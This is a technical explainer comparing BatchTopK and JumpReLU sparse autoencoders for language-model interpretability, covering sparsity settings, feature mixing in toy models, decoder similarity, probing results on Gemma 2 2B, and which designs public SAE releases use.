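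These comparisons come from the same experiments as the comparison with TopK, but they are less exact because JumpReLU has no setting for L0. Bussmann and colleagues chose penalty coefficients that brought its L0 near 16, 32 and 64, but they don't list the resulting values. They left JumpReLU out of the comparison across dictionary sizes because they could not fix its L0. Too many active latents could explain JumpReLU's lower CE degradation on Gemma, and too few could explain its higher NMSE. A mismatch in L0 can't explain both results, because it would move both measures in the same direction.

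The training budget may also have favored BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues trained every SAE on one billion tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues had trained theirs on eight billion. Both groups used a window of 0.001, but Bussmann and colleagues don't mention how they scaled the inputs. If the inputs had length $\sqrt{768}$, the window would be 28 times narrower relative to the activations than it would be for inputs of length 1.

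With the longer training, JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B reconstructed at least as well as TopK SAEs and often slightly better. Human raters and a language model judged the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable. That study did not include BatchTopK, which had not yet appeared. The 2024 evidence therefore favors BatchTopK over JumpReLU on a small model with a modest training budget, but does not show which is better on the larger model.

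### Toy models with known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso question whether designs should be ranked by their error at a given L0. They built synthetic inputs from perpendicular feature directions, so they knew which directions a correct SAE should learn and how many features were present on average, which they call the true L0. Most of their toy SAEs used BatchTopK because it sets L0 directly.

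The smallest model has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a small component of the first feature. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and absent when the features were uncorrelated.

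A larger model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE again learned the true features when its L0 was set to 11. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many remained correct.

Too low an L0 early in training also did lasting harm. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong features, while one that started at 20 and came down to 11 ended with the correct ones.

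This mixing lowers the squared error. In an example with two features of strength 1 and one active latent allowed per input, 40% of inputs contain only the first feature, 40% contain both, and the rest contain neither. A latent that points exactly along the first feature has no error on the first group and an error of 1 on the second, so the average over all inputs is 0.4. A latent that points along 0.6 of the first feature plus 0.4 of the second, rescaled to length one, represents neither feature cleanly, but its error is 0.308 on the first group and 0.077 on the second, for an average of 0.154.

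Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for SAEs without biases. If some inputs have more active features than the budget allows, small changes that mix features can lower the error, so the correct SAE isn't even a local optimum. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together, so it also implies mixing between uncorrelated features, which the trained toy SAEs did not show. Biases probably explain the difference. A decoder bias can supply the average contribution of a feature that doesn't fit in the budget, and mixing then lowers the error only when features are correlated.

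### The case against comparing errors at equal L0

At an L0 of 5 in the 50-feature model, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built from the true features had an error of 4.88. On a plot of error against L0, the usual way to compare designs, the correct SAE would look far worse than the incorrect one, and so would any training method that always found the true features.

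For their 2024 Gemma results, Bussmann and colleagues used an L0 of 16 to 64 on layer 12, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right value at around 200 to 250. A lower NMSE at such a low L0 could come from more feature mixing, so BatchTopK's lead in NMSE is weak evidence that its latents are better. This doesn't establish that JumpReLU is better, because nothing shows that BatchTopK mixes features more than JumpReLU does at low L0.

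The objection applies less to a comparison of a BatchTopK SAE before and after conversion. Both versions have the same decoder columns, so neither can gain an advantage by learning more mixed ones.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B

Real language models don't come with a list of true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a symptom of mixing. If many latents absorb the same extra feature, their decoder columns all tilt toward it and become more alike. Decoder similarity measures this as the average absolute cosine between pairs of columns:

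$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

In the toy models, it was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The JumpReLU SAEs, which used Anthropic's variant, also had an L0 close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, so the coefficient seemed to need little tuning.

The study's second measure was sparse probing, with classifiers that use only 16 latents, on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. In BatchTopK SAEs trained on activations from 500 million tokens at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Below that L0, decoder similarity rose sharply.

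Chanin and Garriga-Alonso directly compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders by training both on layer 12 activations from Gemma 2 2B, using one billion tokens and a wide range of L0 values.

| | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|
| L0 with the lowest decoder similarity | About 200 | About 250–300 |
| Decoder similarity at high L0 | Rises clearly | Rises much less |
| Sparse probing at low L0 | Poor | Similarly poor |
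| Sparse probing at high L0 | Clearly worse than JumpReLU | Clearly better than BatchTopK |
| Threshold as L0 rises | Falls | Rises |
| Spread of encoder biases | Wide | Narrower |

The probing F1 scores all lie roughly between 0.78 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect, so even the clear differences are only a few hundredths. These differences also appear at an L0 well above what most researchers use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed public SAEs and found that most have an L0 below 100. The two designs performed alike in that range, which suggests that a BatchTopK user at k = 32 or 64 loses little by using one threshold for all latents.

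The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because the JumpReLU SAEs also had a different sparsity penalty, a different remedy for dead latents and a learning rate of 0.0002 instead of 0.0003. Any of these differences could have helped at high L0.

### Can one threshold be too high and too low?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the thresholds are part of the explanation. They see no reason why every latent should have the same ideal threshold. If the ideal thresholds differ, a global threshold will be too low for some latents, which will fire when their feature is absent, and too high for others, which will fail to fire when theirs is present.

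In a hypothetical case with two latents, the first has a pre-activation of about 3 when its feature is present and up to 1.0 when it is absent. The second has a pre-activation of about 0.8 when its feature is present and at most 0.2 when it is absent. No global threshold works for both, because it would have to be above 1.0 to keep the first latent inactive when its feature is absent and below 0.8 to let the second activate when its feature is present. JumpReLU can learn a threshold of 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

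The encoder bias, which partially substitutes for separate thresholds in BatchTopK, could help. Adding 0.5 to the second latent's bias raises its values to 1.3 and 0.7, so a global threshold of 1.1 works for both latents. But the second latent then contributes 1.3 to the reconstruction instead of 0.8. Doubling its encoder weights and halving its decoder column instead would avoid that error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed the length of every BatchTopK decoder column at one, so the column can't be halved. Even without that constraint, the selection step would provide no gradient to encourage this rescaling.

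As evidence, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected inputs onto the decoder columns of BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000, and plotted histograms of the projections. Columns that mix many features should have larger projections for arbitrary inputs, whether positive or negative, which widens the peak around zero. The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. It was even narrower at 750, but a large hump also appeared at projections above 10. They interpreted this as a sign that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

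This suspicion has some support, but the histograms don't test it directly. They pool all latents, so they can't show which ones fire too often or too rarely, and a hump could have other causes. A direct test would be to freeze the weights of a converted SAE and learn only its thresholds, as suggested earlier.

The thresholds from training are also hard to interpret. BatchTopK's threshold falls as L0 rises, as expected, since more latents exceed a lower threshold. JumpReLU's thresholds are much lower on average, but they rise with L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this rise may offset the encoder biases, which also rise.

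That would resolve the paradox, because a latent fires when its pre-activation, before the bias is added, exceeds $\theta_j - b_j$. If the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3 while the bias rises from −0.2 to 0.4, this difference falls from 0.3 to −0.1, and the latent fires more often despite its higher threshold.

The same point weakens another piece of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that latents need different thresholds, which is that JumpReLU's thresholds spread out more as L0 rises. BatchTopK's biases vary more than JumpReLU's, so the effective threshold, $\theta_j - b_j$ adjusted for the length of each latent's encoder weights, could vary just as much in both designs. The paper reports thresholds and biases separately, and a plot of the effective threshold would be more informative.

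### Setting L0 and training long enough

A researcher who wants an average of 32 active latents can set k to 32 with BatchTopK, but with the original JumpReLU loss has to guess the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$, train an SAE, measure L0 and try again. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one model is little help in choosing one for another. Bussmann and colleagues raised $\lambda$ fivefold on GPT-2 Small, from 0.0008 to 0.004, and twentyfold on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.001 to 0.02, to cover the same range from k = 64 down to k = 16.

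JumpReLU can also aim at a target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the penalty

$$\lambda \left( \frac{L_0(x)}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

on Gemma 2 9B and got SAEs whose L0 ended close to the target, with about the same trade-off between error and sparsity as before. As written, the formula applies to each input separately, so it also discourages variation between inputs. With a target of 32 and a standard deviation of 20, the variation alone contributes $20^2/32^2 \approx 0.39$ to the average penalty, while an average L0 that is 5% off contributes only 0.0025. This pushes the SAE toward the same count on every input, which is the rigidity that BatchTopK avoids. Applying the penalty to the batch average instead would remove the effect.

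The original loss also needs a lot of data. The SAELens guide from Decode Research recommends two billion tokens or more. If L0 hasn't dropped by the end of training, the guide advises widening the window and perhaps raising the initial threshold.

The optimizer's step size is probably one reason. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start thresholds at 0.001 and train their logarithms using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00007. When successive gradients are consistent, Adam changes the logarithm by roughly the learning rate at each step. A threshold would then take about 48,000 steps, or 200 million tokens, to rise from 0.001 to the earlier estimate of 0.028. This is close to a best case, because the gradients for any one threshold are sparse and noisy.

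Decode Research describes Anthropic's variant as a bit easier to train, though it has more settings to choose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed only one billion tokens with it. The SAELens guide calls both BatchTopK and JumpReLU state of the art, with JumpReLU "potentially even superior" but trickier to train. Chanin is a SAELens developer, so the guide and his paper with Garriga-Alonso aren't independent judgments.

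Once training works, JumpReLU has two advantages over BatchTopK. Each training step compares pre-activations with thresholds instead of searching for the largest values among millions. The trained SAE is also ready for inference, with no need to estimate a threshold or check the effect of switching to one. Developers still have to measure L0 on new data, because neither learned nor converted thresholds guarantee a fixed L0.

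Learned thresholds also allow a direct penalty on latents that fire too often. JumpReLU SAEs tend to have a few latents that fire on over 10% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents, and fewer than 0.06% of these, or at most 79, fired that often. But 79 latents firing on a tenth of all tokens would account for about eight of the active latents on an average token. In an earlier note, Anthropic found that such latents are common in methods that reduce shrinkage and seem harmful mainly when L0 is high.

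### What open releases use

Google DeepMind's large public collections use JumpReLU. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It justifies using JumpReLU by its slightly better trade-off between error and sparsity and the control it gives over training. Training uses a quadratic penalty around a target L0, with targets from 10 to 150, and a second penalty on latents that fire very often. The original window and initial threshold, both 0.001, are kept.

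The 2026 collection for Qwen3 models also uses JumpReLU. BatchTopK SAEs are publicly available too, including those that *SAEBench* evaluates on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. An organization that trains hundreds of SAEs can spread the work of tuning JumpReLU over all of them, while someone who needs a single SAE at a chosen L0 benefits more from BatchTopK's simplicity.

SAELens labels converted BatchTopK SAEs as JumpReLU, so the stored thresholds are a better guide than the label to how a published SAE was trained. If the thresholds are all equal, the SAE is almost certainly a converted BatchTopK model. If they differ, they may have been learned during training, or they may come from a BatchTopK SAE whose decoder columns were rescaled after conversion.
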